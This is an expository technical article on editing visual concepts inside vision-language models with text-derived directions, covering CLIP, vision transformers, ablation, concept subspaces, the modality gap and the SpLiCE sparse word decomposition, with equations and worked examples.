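# Editing visual concepts with text inside vision-language models

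## How vision-language models represent images

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. It first turns an image into vectors, lists of numbers that it can then compare with text or turn into words. These vectors contain the information the model has extracted from the image, so a researcher can edit them without changing the image itself. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) did this with a photograph of a man ironing that also shows a yellow taxi. They passed the photograph through the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B, an openly released model, and shifted the vectors that cover the taxi away from "yellow" and towards "pink", along a direction computed from the two words and the model's derivatives. They did not change the pixels or the model's weights. When they then asked the model for two unusual things about the image,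 without mentioning colour, it described a pink taxi.

Concept-editing methods find the part of an image's representation that a word or phrase names (a *concept*, such as "yellow" or "beach"), then remove, weaken or replace it. The edits they can make depend on how the model represents images as vectors. CLIP-type models reduce an image to a single vector and compare it with vectors for text. Models that answer in text pass many vectors, usually one for each small region of the image, to a language model, which generates the reply.

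### CLIP

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, introduced CLIP, a pair of encoders that they trained on 400 million images with their captions. One encoder takes an image and the other takes a text. Each outputs one vector, the *embedding*, and both embeddings have the same length, so that one can measure how closely an image $I$ and a text $t$ agree by the cosine of the angle between them:

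$$\mathrm{sim}(I,t) = \frac{\langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\, M_{\text{text}}(t)\rangle}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert \, \lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It ignores their lengths.

Training is *contrastive*. CLIP computes all $k^2$ similarities between the $k$ images in a batch and their $k$ captions. For each image, it multiplies the $k$ similarities by a learned scale, capped at 100, and converts the results into probabilities that sum to one. The loss is large when the image's own caption gets a low probability. CLIP computes a second loss in the same way from each caption to the images, and gradient descent adjusts both encoders to reduce the two losses. The images need no category labels. The encoders learn whatever helps to distinguish the right caption from the wrong ones in the batch. Captions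 mention colours, places and materials as well as objects, so the embedding can reflect all of these.

A trained CLIP can classify images into categories that nobody specified during training, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes each category into a template such as "a photo of a {class}", encodes the resulting sentences, and picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine with the image's. With invented scores for a picture of a taxi, and a scale of 100, the calculation looks like this:

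| Caption | Cosine | Cosine × 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a taxi | 0.27 | 27 | 98.2% |
| a photo of a bus | 0.23 | 23 | 1.8% |
| a photo of a bicycle | 0.18 | 18 | 0.01% |

Even the highest cosine is low, which is normal for CLIP because its image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space (the *modality gap*). The prediction depends only on the differences between the captions' cosines, and the scale turns a difference of 0.04 into near certainty. An edit that moves the image embedding a short way towards "bus" can therefore change the answer.

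### The vision transformer

CLIP's image encoder can have several architectures, but the methods that look inside it mostly rely on the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted from language processing in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches yields 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns each patch's values into a vector. The model adds to each vector a *position embedding*, a learned set of numbers that marks the patch's location in the image. It also puts an extra vector that belongs to no patch, the *class token*, at the front of the sequence. The class token collects information from the other vectors, and its final state becomes the representation of the whole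 image.

The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block followed by a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). In the attention block, vectors exchange information through several parallel *heads*. The large model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 24 layers with 16 heads each, or 384 heads in all. A head gives every token in the sequence a weight that determines how much the token contributes, with the weights summing to one. It multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix, which determines what information is carried over, and adds up the weighted results. The MLP works on each token separately.

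Neither block overwrites the vector that it receives. It adds its output to it:

$$\hat{Z}^{l} = Z^{l-1} + \mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1}), \qquad Z^{l} = \hat{Z}^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat{Z}^{l})$$

Here $Z^l$ is the set of all token vectors after layer $l$, and MSA is the attention block with all its heads. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. The final class token equals its starting value plus everything each block added to it.

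Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, built on that fact. CLIP obtains its image embedding by multiplying the final class token by one more matrix, $P$ (unrelated to the patch size above), and a matrix acts on a sum term by term:

$$M_{\text{image}}(I) = P[Z^0]_{cls} + \sum_{l} P[\mathrm{MSA}^l(Z^{l-1})]_{cls} + \sum_{l} P[\mathrm{MLP}^l(\hat{Z}^l)]_{cls}$$

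The equation leaves out a normalisation step, which is treated separately. Each attention term splits further into one piece for every head and every patch that the head attends to. All the pieces lie in the space that images share with text, so each can be compared with a caption's embedding, just as the full image embedding can. A component's *direct effect* is what it adds to this sum. A component can also act indirectly, because later layers use its output, but the sum does not trace these indirect effects back to the component.

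### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model that answers questions joins a vision encoder to a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early and very simple example. LLaVA uses a CLIP vision transformer as the encoder and adds a *projector*, in this case a single learned matrix, which maps the encoder's vectors to the size of the language model's word embeddings. The mapped vectors are called *visual tokens*. In a related model examined in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026), one 336-pixel view of an image becomes 576 visual tokens. The language model receives them in the same sequence as the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, where the patch vectors enter the context like the embedding of any other token.

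The language model processes the sequence and ends with a vector $\mathbf{h}$ at the last position. Every entry $t$ in its vocabulary has a vector $\mathbf{w}_t$ of its own, and the match between the two gives a score, $z_t = \mathbf{w}_t^\top \mathbf{h}$, which the model converts into the probability that $t$ comes next:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}}}$$

In Qwen3-VL-4B, $\mathbf{h}$ has 2,560 numbers and the vocabulary has 151,936 entries. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. A successful edit raises the score of "pink" above that of "yellow" when the answer needs a colour word.

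An edit to CLIP changes one vector, but in these vision-language models a taxi covers many visual tokens, and each may carry evidence of its colour. De Senneville and colleagues therefore shifted all the tokens in the region they had marked.

*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a newer design. Its encoder is a version of SigLIP-2, a later relative of CLIP, and its projector is a two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token. Qwen Team first trained the projector alone, then trained the encoder, projector and language model together on about a trillion tokens. After that much joint training, there is little reason to expect the encoder's vectors to still line up with SigLIP-2's original text encoder, so methods for answering models need another way to find the direction for a word.

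Qwen3-VL also feeds image information into the language model at more than one point. Besides the visual tokens at the input, it takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, a scheme called DeepStack. If only the input tokens are edited, these untouched features might still carry the old colour. Du and colleagues tested which entry point determines the model's answer. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, fed the recoloured version to one entry point and the original to the others, and asked about the object's colour. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a change at the input moved answers about the recoloured object towards blue by 69 percentage points more than answers about an unedited object in the same picture. A change at the later entry points had practically no such effect. The original DeepStack model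 showed the reverse, with 63% of answers about the object changing when the later entry points got the recoloured version and 5% when the input did. Editing the input tokens therefore has a good chance of changing the colour the model reports in Qwen3-VL, but a poor chance in the original DeepStack model, despite their similar designs.

### What counts as a text-driven, training-free edit

An edit is *text-driven* if a word or phrase determines what changes. It is *training-free* if finding and applying it requires neither gradient updates to the model's weights nor training a new network. A training-free edit can still use averages, projections and derivatives, and it can change a weight matrix by direct calculation.

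Fine-tuning is the clearest example of a method outside the definition. It adjusts the model's weights over many examples, and the change persists for every later image, whereas shifting a vector affects only the images to which someone applies the shift.

Trained probes are harder to distinguish from text-based editing because they also produce a direction inside the model. A linear probe is a classifier trained on the model's vectors for labelled images to predict a concept, and its weights serve as the concept's direction. De Senneville and colleagues object that each concept needs its own labels, that a probe for blue doesn't help with yellow, and that a probe can find information the model never uses. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a network trained on a large collection of the model's vectors to rewrite each one as a few active features from a large dictionary, but someone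 still has to work out what each feature means. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, applied both tools to image tokens. *Learning to Steer* (2025) also relies on training, using a small extra module that learns to predict a suitable shift for each input.

A single study can use both training-free and trained methods. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* takes directions from a text-only language model and applies them to its multimodal counterpart. It finds these directions with "mean shift", which uses averages and is training-free, and with probes and sparse autoencoders, which are trained. The distinction between an average and a probe is partly a convention. The probe that de Senneville and colleagues used for comparison has a closed-form solution and takes no gradient steps, but it counts as trained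 because it is a new classifier fitted to labels. Authors also use "training-free" differently. *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (2025) calls its framework training-free, although, as its title indicates, the shifts it analyses come from fine-tuning.

Editing the picture is different from editing its vectors directly. When Du and colleagues recoloured an object, the encoder processed the new pixels and produced new vectors throughout the image, even for patches outside the object, because attention mixes information across patches. Editing the vectors directly skips the encoder, so it may produce a combination of vectors that no real photograph would. Recoloured photographs are a useful check on this risk.

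The taxi edit is a borderline case of a training-free method. To find its directions, de Senneville and colleagues needed sample images with the relevant object marked, up to 16 for each of a handful of concepts in their main tests, and a backward pass through the language model to compute derivatives. This took 0.37 seconds per image for a yes-or-no question and 185 seconds for an open one, on a single older graphics card. Training also uses backward passes, but here the derivatives supply a direction and the weights don't change, so the method counts as training-free. Gandelsman and colleagues also need a set of images, to compute averages.

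### Ablation

To find out what a component does, researchers often remove its output and see what changes. *Zero-ablation* replaces the output with zero. *Mean-ablation* replaces it with its average over many images, which removes only the part of the output specific to the current image.

The two can disagree. Suppose that the taxi picture scores 27 for "taxi" and 23 for "bus", as in the earlier example, and that one attention head supplies 9 of the 27 points and 3 of the 23. Suppose also that across thousands of assorted images the same head supplies 8 points to "taxi" and 3 to "bus" on average. (The numbers are invented, and ignore the rescaling of the embedding that the cosine involves.)

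| | "taxi" | "bus" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 27 | 23 | taxi |
| Head zero-ablated | 27 − 9 = 18 | 23 − 3 = 20 | bus |
| Head mean-ablated | 27 − 9 + 8 = 26 | 23 − 3 + 3 = 23 | taxi |

The head favours "taxi" almost regardless of the picture, and its response to this one amounts to only one point, so zero-ablation would wrongly suggest that it recognises taxis. Zeroing the head also removed a constant that the other components' scores depended on. In their study of CLIP, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation. They replaced only each component's direct effect with its average over the validation images of ImageNet, a standard classification dataset, and measured the drop in zero-shot accuracy. Later layers still received each component's real output, so a component that works mainly through those layers would look unimportant on this test.

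A small drop in accuracy after ablation also does not show that a model makes little use of the ablated entries. Du and colleagues set image entries in the original DeepStack model to zero and asked it about objects' attributes. Accuracy was 79.50% with all entries intact and never fell below 76.05% when either the input entries or the later entries were zeroed. Yet the later entries decided most of the colour answers when the two sources conflicted, so the model relied on them when they were present, even though it could answer almost as accurately without them.

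## A concept as a direction or subspace defined by text

Before editing a concept, one has to find where it lies in the embedding. Since CLIP's text and image embeddings share a space, the simplest method is to embed a single phrase, such as "red", and use the result as the direction for red.

The text embedding of a concept such as "red" contains much more than the concept. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took 5,000 captioned images from a standard dataset and measured the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of every two images, and of every two captions. The average was close to 0.5 for both images and captions, although most pairs showed or described unrelated scenes. Caption embeddings therefore share a large component, and moving an image's embedding along the embedding of "red" also moves it along that component.

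Subtracting one phrase from another removes what they share:

$$d_{\text{red}} = M_{\text{text}}(\text{"a photo of a red car"}) - M_{\text{text}}(\text{"a photo of a car"})$$

Subtraction cancels the common part and most of the car's contribution. The difference may still depend on the car, since "red" could change the embedding of a car differently from that of a dress. Averaging the difference over several objects reduces this dependence.

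A concept such as colour needs more than one direction, because it has many values. To find a *concept subspace* for colour, one can embed many colour phrases, subtract their average and apply principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the phrases vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first $k$ directions, each scaled to length 1, form the columns of a matrix $V$, an *orthonormal basis* for the subspace. Any embedding $x$ then splits into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

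$$x = VV^\top x + (I - VV^\top)\,x$$

Here $V^\top x$ measures $x$ along each of the $k$ directions, and multiplying by $V$ turns the measurements back into a vector. Dropping the first term removes the concept.

In an invented two-dimensional example, "yellow" has the single direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the image is $x = (2, 1)$. The image's component along $v$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so removing yellow subtracts $2v = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $v$. If "taxi" has the direction $(1, 0)$, the edit also lowers the image's taxi score from 2 to 0.8, because the two directions overlap. The taxi score would stay the same for every image only if the directions were at right angles.

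### Embeddings as sums of parts

All three methods rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions or subspaces in a model's representation space. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui et al., 2023) starts from this idea and gives the best-known example, which is that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman" in word embeddings.

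A stronger claim is that the whole embedding is a sum, with one part for each attribute. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, call a set of embeddings *decomposable* if every combination of, say, a colour and an object satisfies

$$u_{(\text{red},\,\text{car})} = u_0 + u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{car}}$$

where $u_0$ is the average of all the combinations, the colour parts sum to zero, and so do the object parts. "Red car" minus "blue car" then equals "red house" minus "blue house" exactly. Trager and colleagues call the parts *ideal words*, since they combine like words but are not the embeddings of any actual words. One finds $u_{\text{red}}$ by averaging the embeddings of "red car", "red house" and every other red object, then subtracting $u_0$. When the real embeddings are not exact sums, these averages still give the closest set that is (in squared distance).

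CLIP's training gives some reason to expect that a text's embedding is a sum of vectors for its parts. The log-probability that CLIP assigns to an image and a text together is, up to a constant, the dot product of their embeddings, so a sum of vectors for parts of the text becomes a product of probabilities. Trager and colleagues prove that text embeddings decompose exactly in this way if and only if the attributes are independent given any image, under the model's probabilities. This is plausible for a photograph of one object, but it fails for a red car beside a blue bicycle, because the right colour depends on which object the caption mentions. A weaker condition is enough for classification. If the most likely colour for an image is the same whichever object the caption names, and the most likely object is the same whichever colour it names, the sums predict the same colour and object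 as the original embeddings.

Trager and colleagues tested the sums on two datasets whose labels pair an attribute with an object. MIT-States contains objects in various conditions, such as a rusty bucket, and UT-Zappos contains shoes labelled by material and type. They compared three sets of text vectors from a CLIP ViT-L/14 model: embeddings of every full pair, embeddings of captions that name only the attribute or only the object ("real words"), and ideal words.

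| Dataset | Text vectors | Both right | Attribute right | Object right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Full pairs | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| | Real words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| | Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT-Zappos | Full pairs | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| | Real words | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| | Ideal words | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

On MIT-States, 360 ideal words performed better than the 28,175 pair embeddings they replaced. On UT-Zappos, they were slightly less accurate on pairs but beat real words on every measure. Averaging over contexts therefore gives a better vector for an attribute than embedding its name alone.

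The same averaging can remove an unwanted concept from a label. On the Waterbirds dataset, CLIP tends to confuse the type of bird with the background. Trager and colleagues averaged each bird's prompt over land and water backgrounds, which raised accuracy in the worst group from 45.3% to 64.6% and average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.0%.

### Do image embeddings add up too?

Trager and colleagues had decomposed only text embeddings. Image embeddings are harder to decompose because a photograph of a red car also contains a street and a sky, and because some combinations of concepts hardly ever occur. Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to image embeddings in *Not Only Text*. They also accounted for the geometry of CLIP's embeddings, which lie on a sphere once scaled to length 1, so an ordinary average of them falls inside the sphere instead of on its surface.

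Their method first finds the sphere's equivalent of an average, the point $\mu$ with the smallest mean squared distance to the embeddings along the surface. It then maps every embedding onto the flat space that touches the sphere at $\mu$, as a map-maker flattens a region of the globe. In that flat space, it averages the images of each combination, giving more weight to images that CLIP matches closely with the combination's text. Averaging over all the combinations that include an attribute yields a vector $v_a$ for the attribute, and an object's vector $v_o$ comes from the same procedure. To build a combination, the method adds $v = v_a + v_o$ and maps the result back to the sphere:

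$$u = \cos(\lVert v \rVert)\,\mu + \sin(\lVert v \rVert)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The supplement to *Not Only Text* compares these sums with ordinary caption embeddings as class vectors for CLIP. The last column covers attribute–object pairs for which the method had no example images.

| Dataset | Class vectors | Attribute right | Object right | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-Zappos | Captions | 24.1% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
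| | Sums of image parts | 36.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| MIT-States | Captions | 33.0% | 52.1% | 45.3% |
| | Sums of image parts | 28.1% | 45.3% | 36.1% |

Part of the gain on UT-Zappos comes from labelled shoe photographs, which were averaged to make the image parts and which the captions did not use. The accuracy on unseen pairs is better evidence of additivity, because the sums identified those pairs more often than captions did even though no image of them went into the averages. The poorer result on MIT-States may reflect a lack of data, since Berasi and colleagues had about 30,000 images for 28,175 possible pairs, compared with about 23,000 images for 192 pairs in UT-Zappos. Their text-based weights had only a small effect, so the structure does not depend on them. *Compositionality with Primitives*, a follow-up from October 2026, keeps the same kind of weighting.

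Berasi and colleagues found that accounting for the sphere on which embeddings lie improved classification over plain averages, and concluded that linear structure is not enough to describe image embeddings. Their method still adds vectors, but in the flat space tangent to the sphere at a chosen average, so an attribute's direction depends on the images used to compute that average.

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) extended the sums to scenes with several objects, rebuilding CLIP's embedding of each scene by adding up a vector for each object. The sums accounted for at least 90% of the variance in text embeddings and 75% to 84% in embeddings of synthetic images. A good approximation can still lose details that a task needs. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026), a text vector for a single object, such as "large red rubber sphere",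 was nearly perfect at retrieving fine-grained attributes. But averaging the vectors for all the objects in a scene into one query gave a Recall@10 of 0.094, compared with 0.230 for plain CLIP. Recall@10 measures how often the right image appears in the first ten results. If each object's vector is a sum of attributes, the total does not show which attribute belongs to which object.

### Subspaces for colour, style and appearance

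Wang and colleagues define a concept's subspace by how a prompt's representation changes when only that concept changes. They work with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, rather than with CLIP embeddings. They represent a prompt $x$ by its *score*, $s[x](y) = \nabla_y \log p(y \mid x)$, which is the direction of change to an image $y$ that most quickly makes it more probable under the prompt. The score is a sum with a separate part for each concept if each concept affects its own aspect of the image, independently of the other concepts' values.

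To find the subspace for artistic style, they would write prompts such as "a mathematician in Art Deco style" and "a mathematician in Impressionist style", which vary the style and keep the content fixed. The differences between the prompts' scores span the subspace. A concept with $L$ possible values needs at most $L-1$ dimensions, so two prompts are enough for a two-valued concept. If $P$ is the projection onto the subspace, which they recompute at each step of image generation, the edit is

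$$s_{\text{edit}} = (I - P)\,s[x_{\text{orig}}] + P\,s[x_{\text{new}}]$$

The edited score keeps everything in the original prompt except its style, which comes from the new prompt.

Choosing prompts that differ in only one respect takes care. Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2023), in *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models*, instead relied on parts of speech, assuming that nouns mostly name objects and adjectives mostly describe appearance. They used CLIP to embed 112,219 nouns, 18,021 adjectives, 7,295 verbs and 3,910 adverbs from WordNet, a large lexical database.

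PCA on the adjectives alone would also pick up directions along which nouns vary. Oldfield and colleagues therefore looked for a subspace in which the adjectives have large components and the other words have small ones. If $X_i$ holds the embeddings of the target class as columns and $X_j$ those of another class, the basis $W$ maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\lVert W^\top X_i \rVert^2 - \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} \lVert W^\top X_j \rVert^2, \qquad W^\top W = I$$

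They set $\lambda$ to ½. At $\lambda = 0$ the second term vanishes and, for centred data, the method reduces to PCA on the target class. The solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the embeddings, so it needs no gradient steps. Like Berasi and colleagues, they worked in a flat space around the average.

The subspaces can separate two meanings of an artist's name. Given such a name, a generator based on CLIP embeddings produced an unpredictable mixture of portraits of the artist and works in the artist's style. Projecting the noun subspace out of the text embedding made the generator reliably produce artworks, while projecting out the adjective subspace made it produce pictures of the person. When Oldfield and colleagues classified images inside their subspaces with a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, accuracy improved on 14 of 15 datasets.

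Grammar is only a rough guide to visual content, however. Oldfield and colleagues discarded every word that appears under more than one part of speech, including "red" and "yellow", which are also nouns. The adjective subspace is also so broad that removing it from every prompt blocks artists' styles but can make ordinary descriptive adjectives ineffective. Oldfield and colleagues therefore built a narrower subspace from the names of 830 artists.

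### Applying text directions to images

The argument for using text directions on images is that training aligns CLIP's two encoders and both represent concepts linearly, so the direction that adds "red" to a text embedding should also add red to an image embedding. This depends on how closely training aligns the encoders, since both could represent concepts linearly but use different directions for red.

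By one measure, it aligns them poorly. Liang and colleagues defined the modality gap as the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding:

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

In CLIP, this vector has length 0.82, while the embeddings themselves have length 1. Part of the gap exists before training, because an encoder with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and different random weights give different cones. Training does not close the gap. When Liang and colleagues trained one model from scratch with its text embeddings adjusted to start with almost no gap (0.04), the gap grew to 0.75. When they moved the trained CLIP model's image and text embeddings closer together, the training loss rose.

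The gap between image and text embeddings matters more for editing than for classification, which only compares captions with one another. If we add the embedding of "red" to an image embedding, much of the shift is towards the region where text embeddings lie and has nothing to do with colour.

*Mean-centring* removes the constant offset. One subtracts the average image embedding from every image and the average text embedding from every text, works with what remains, and adds the image average back after an edit. Differences between phrases need no centring, because the text average cancels:

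$$(t_1 - \mu_{\text{text}}) - (t_2 - \mu_{\text{text}}) = t_1 - t_2$$

Trager and colleagues say that image and text embeddings need not coincide, as long as *differences* within one modality line up with differences within the other. In a supporting experiment, they searched for images of a particular garment in a described setting. They started with the embedding of a caption about "a shirt", added the average embedding of five photographs of the garment, and subtracted the average embedding of all the shirt photographs. The score, which is higher when the right image ranks nearer the top, was 37.0, compared with 22.1 without the subtraction and 28.4 for a rival method that trained new text tokens.

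The subtraction clearly helped to isolate the garment. But the experiment is weak evidence that the two kinds of difference align, because the search compared the garment difference, which itself came from photographs, with other photographs. The search scored each image by adding this match to the image's match with the caption.

CLIP's own scores cannot show whether a direction defined by text captures a visual concept. Let $d = t_1 - t_2$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are CLIP's text embeddings of "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a car". For any image, adding $\alpha d$ to its embedding, with $\alpha > 0$, raises the first caption's lead over the second by $\alpha\, d^\top d$ before any rescaling, whether or not the new vector resembles the embedding of a real red car. A convincing test needs another standard, such as embeddings of real images that have the concept.

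Centring and differences correct only for a constant offset, but the two modalities may also vary along different directions. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) centres the embeddings, then applies canonical correlation analysis. This rescales each modality so that it varies equally in all directions, then finds pairs of directions, one for images and one for text, along which matching images and captions are most strongly correlated. A concept can therefore have a different direction in each modality, which a raw text difference does not allow. The calculation has an exact solution and does not change CLIP's weights, but it requires paired image and text embeddings.

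### Properties and phrases that fit poorly

A continuous property, such as how burnt a pizza is, has no natural list of values. Two phrases can give it a direction, but not a scale. Berasi and colleagues multiplied their vector for "burnt" by factors from 0 to 2.5, added each result to the vector for "pizza", and generated images from the sums. The pizzas looked more burnt as the factor rose, but this doesn't show that equal increases in the factor make a pizza look more burnt by equal amounts.

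If a set contains only two values, such as "hot" and "cold", centring makes their ideal words exact negatives of each other, $u_{\text{hot}} = -u_{\text{cold}}$. The same would happen with "car" and "house", so the opposite signs do not show that the model represents hot and cold as opposites. Moving backwards along the direction "red car" minus "car" does not lead to any particular colour, because "car" does not specify one. Replacing red with green requires a difference that includes both words, such as "green car" minus "red car".

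Some phrases have meanings that their words don't convey separately. When Trager and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a green house", the word "house" altered the meaning of "green". They then computed ideal words from five colours and four objects, and the sum $u_0 + u_{\text{green}} + u_{\text{house}}$ produced houses that were green in colour. If the embedding of "green house" contains an extra component $\delta$ for the meaning "greenhouse", averaging leaves only a fifth of $\delta$ in $u_{\text{green}}$ for this set, and a third for a set of three colours and two objects. The sum is therefore useful for changing colours, but it would work poorly for finding images of greenhouses.

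Adding the vectors for two concepts can also give a vector close to a third concept. Berasi and colleagues found that "tiger" plus "horse" was close to "zebra", and "dog" plus "forest" was close to "bear". Their vector for "boat" was linked to water, presumably because boats are usually photographed on water, so combining it with "desert" did not work properly.

In other cases no common direction exists. Wang and colleagues give the example of sex in humans and deer, on which their method failed. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so the visual signs of being male depend on the species, and a direction computed from "a man" and "a woman" contains no information about antlers.

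## An image embedding as a sparse sum of words

A direction for "yellow" measures only one concept. To describe everything in an image's embedding, we can write it as a weighted sum of word vectors, such as 0.3 times "taxi" plus 0.2 times "yellow" plus 0.1 times "street". The words and their weights describe the image, and setting a weight to zero removes that word's contribution. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) developed a method for doing this with existing CLIP models, without any training.

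### Choosing the words and their weights

SpLiCE uses the same dictionary for every task. Bhalla and colleagues collected the most frequent words and two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million images with text. They filtered out captions that were not safe for work and removed near-duplicates, so that no two entries had embeddings with a cosine similarity above 0.9. They also removed phrases whose embedding was almost the average of the embeddings of their two words. The final dictionary has 10,000 single words, such as "coffee", and 5,000 phrases, such as "birthday party".

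SpLiCE subtracts the mean image embedding from the image embedding and the mean word embedding from each word embedding, then rescales the results to length 1. The resulting image vector is $z$, and the word vectors are the columns of a matrix $C$. In the main experiments, which use an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 model, $z$ has 512 numbers and $C$ has 15,000 columns. Infinitely many weighted sums of the word vectors can therefore usually produce the same embedding, so SpLiCE needs a rule for choosing among them.

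Ideally, it would choose the sum with the fewest words that comes close enough to $z$. Finding that sum would mean searching through combinations of words, so Bhalla and colleagues solve an easier problem, known as the Lasso:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - z \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the sum and the image. The second is the total of the weights multiplied by $2\lambda$, so a word gets a weight only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list. Bhalla and colleagues set it so that images got between 5 and 20 words. SpLiCE solves this problem separately for each image and doesn't change CLIP's parameters. To turn the list back into an embedding, it adds up the weighted word vectors, adds the average image embedding and rescales the result to length 1.

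The weights cannot be negative, because a negative amount of a concept rarely means anything. "Tiger", for example, has no opposite. Even antonyms do not point in opposite directions in CLIP. After the average embedding of the whole vocabulary was subtracted from each word's embedding, 71 pairs of antonyms had an average cosine of 0.14, whereas exact opposites would have a cosine of −1. Putting "not" in front of a word changed its embedding little, with an average cosine of 0.61 between the two versions.

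### Why similarity scores are not weights

Using the cosine between the image and each word as that word's weight doesn't work, as a two-dimensional example shows. As in the earlier example, let "taxi" be (1, 0) and "yellow" be (0.6, 0.8). The image is now (0.8, 0.6), and all three vectors have length 1.

The image's similarity is 0.8 to "taxi" and 0.96 to "yellow". But adding 0.8 times "taxi" to 0.96 times "yellow" gives about (1.38, 0.77), which is more than 1.5 times as long as the image's embedding. The two words' embeddings overlap, so the sum includes the shared part twice.

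Only "yellow" contributes to the second coordinate, so its weight is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. At that weight, it contributes 0.45 to the first coordinate, and "taxi" supplies the remaining 0.35.

The penalty in the Lasso lowers both weights. While both are above zero, the solution is

$$w_{\text{taxi}} = 0.35 - 0.625\lambda, \qquad w_{\text{yellow}} = 0.75 - 0.625\lambda$$

| | "taxi" | "yellow" |
|---|---|---|
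| Similarity to the image | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Exact weight (λ = 0) | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Weight at λ = 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Weight at λ = 0.56 | 0 | 0.40 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the sum is shorter than the image embedding but points in almost the same direction, with a cosine above 0.999. "Taxi" drops out once $\lambda$ reaches 0.56, even though its similarity to the image is 0.8, because "yellow" already accounts for much of what "taxi" would add and the rest is too small to outweigh the penalty.

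If the image were (0.6, 0.8), the same vector as "yellow", its similarity to "taxi" would still be 0.6, but its "taxi" weight would be zero. Similarity measures how close a word is to the image, while weight measures how much of the word is used in the sum once the other words are included.

The example also shows a limit of editing by weights. Setting the "yellow" weight to zero leaves only "taxi", which is (1, 0) after rescaling. This vector still has a similarity of 0.6 to "yellow", because the two words' vectors overlap. Projecting out the "yellow" direction would reduce that similarity to zero.

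### When an image is a sum of words

Bhalla and colleagues set out conditions under which a short sum of words would reproduce an image's embedding exactly. They imagine that an image and its caption both come from a list of concepts, each present in some amount, together with details that have nothing to do with meaning, such as lighting or the choice between two synonyms. They then require four things:

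1. Each image or caption involves only a few concepts.
2. CLIP's embeddings reflect the concepts and ignore the other details.
3. The embeddings are linear in the concepts, so the embedding of several concepts is the sum of their separate embeddings, each multiplied by its amount.
4. An image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.

In the proof, the second condition implies that the image embedding depends only on the amounts of the concepts. The third implies that the embedding is a weighted sum of one vector per concept, and the first implies that only a few of those vectors have non-zero weights. The fourth lets us replace each concept's image vector with its text vector.

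The formal version in the appendix adds a fifth condition, that the text vector for a concept is the embedding of its word. This condition is doubtful, because Trager and colleagues found that averaging an attribute's embedding over many contexts gave a better vector than embedding its name alone. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that the conditions hold exactly, and they use the centring step to try to bring CLIP closer to meeting the fourth.

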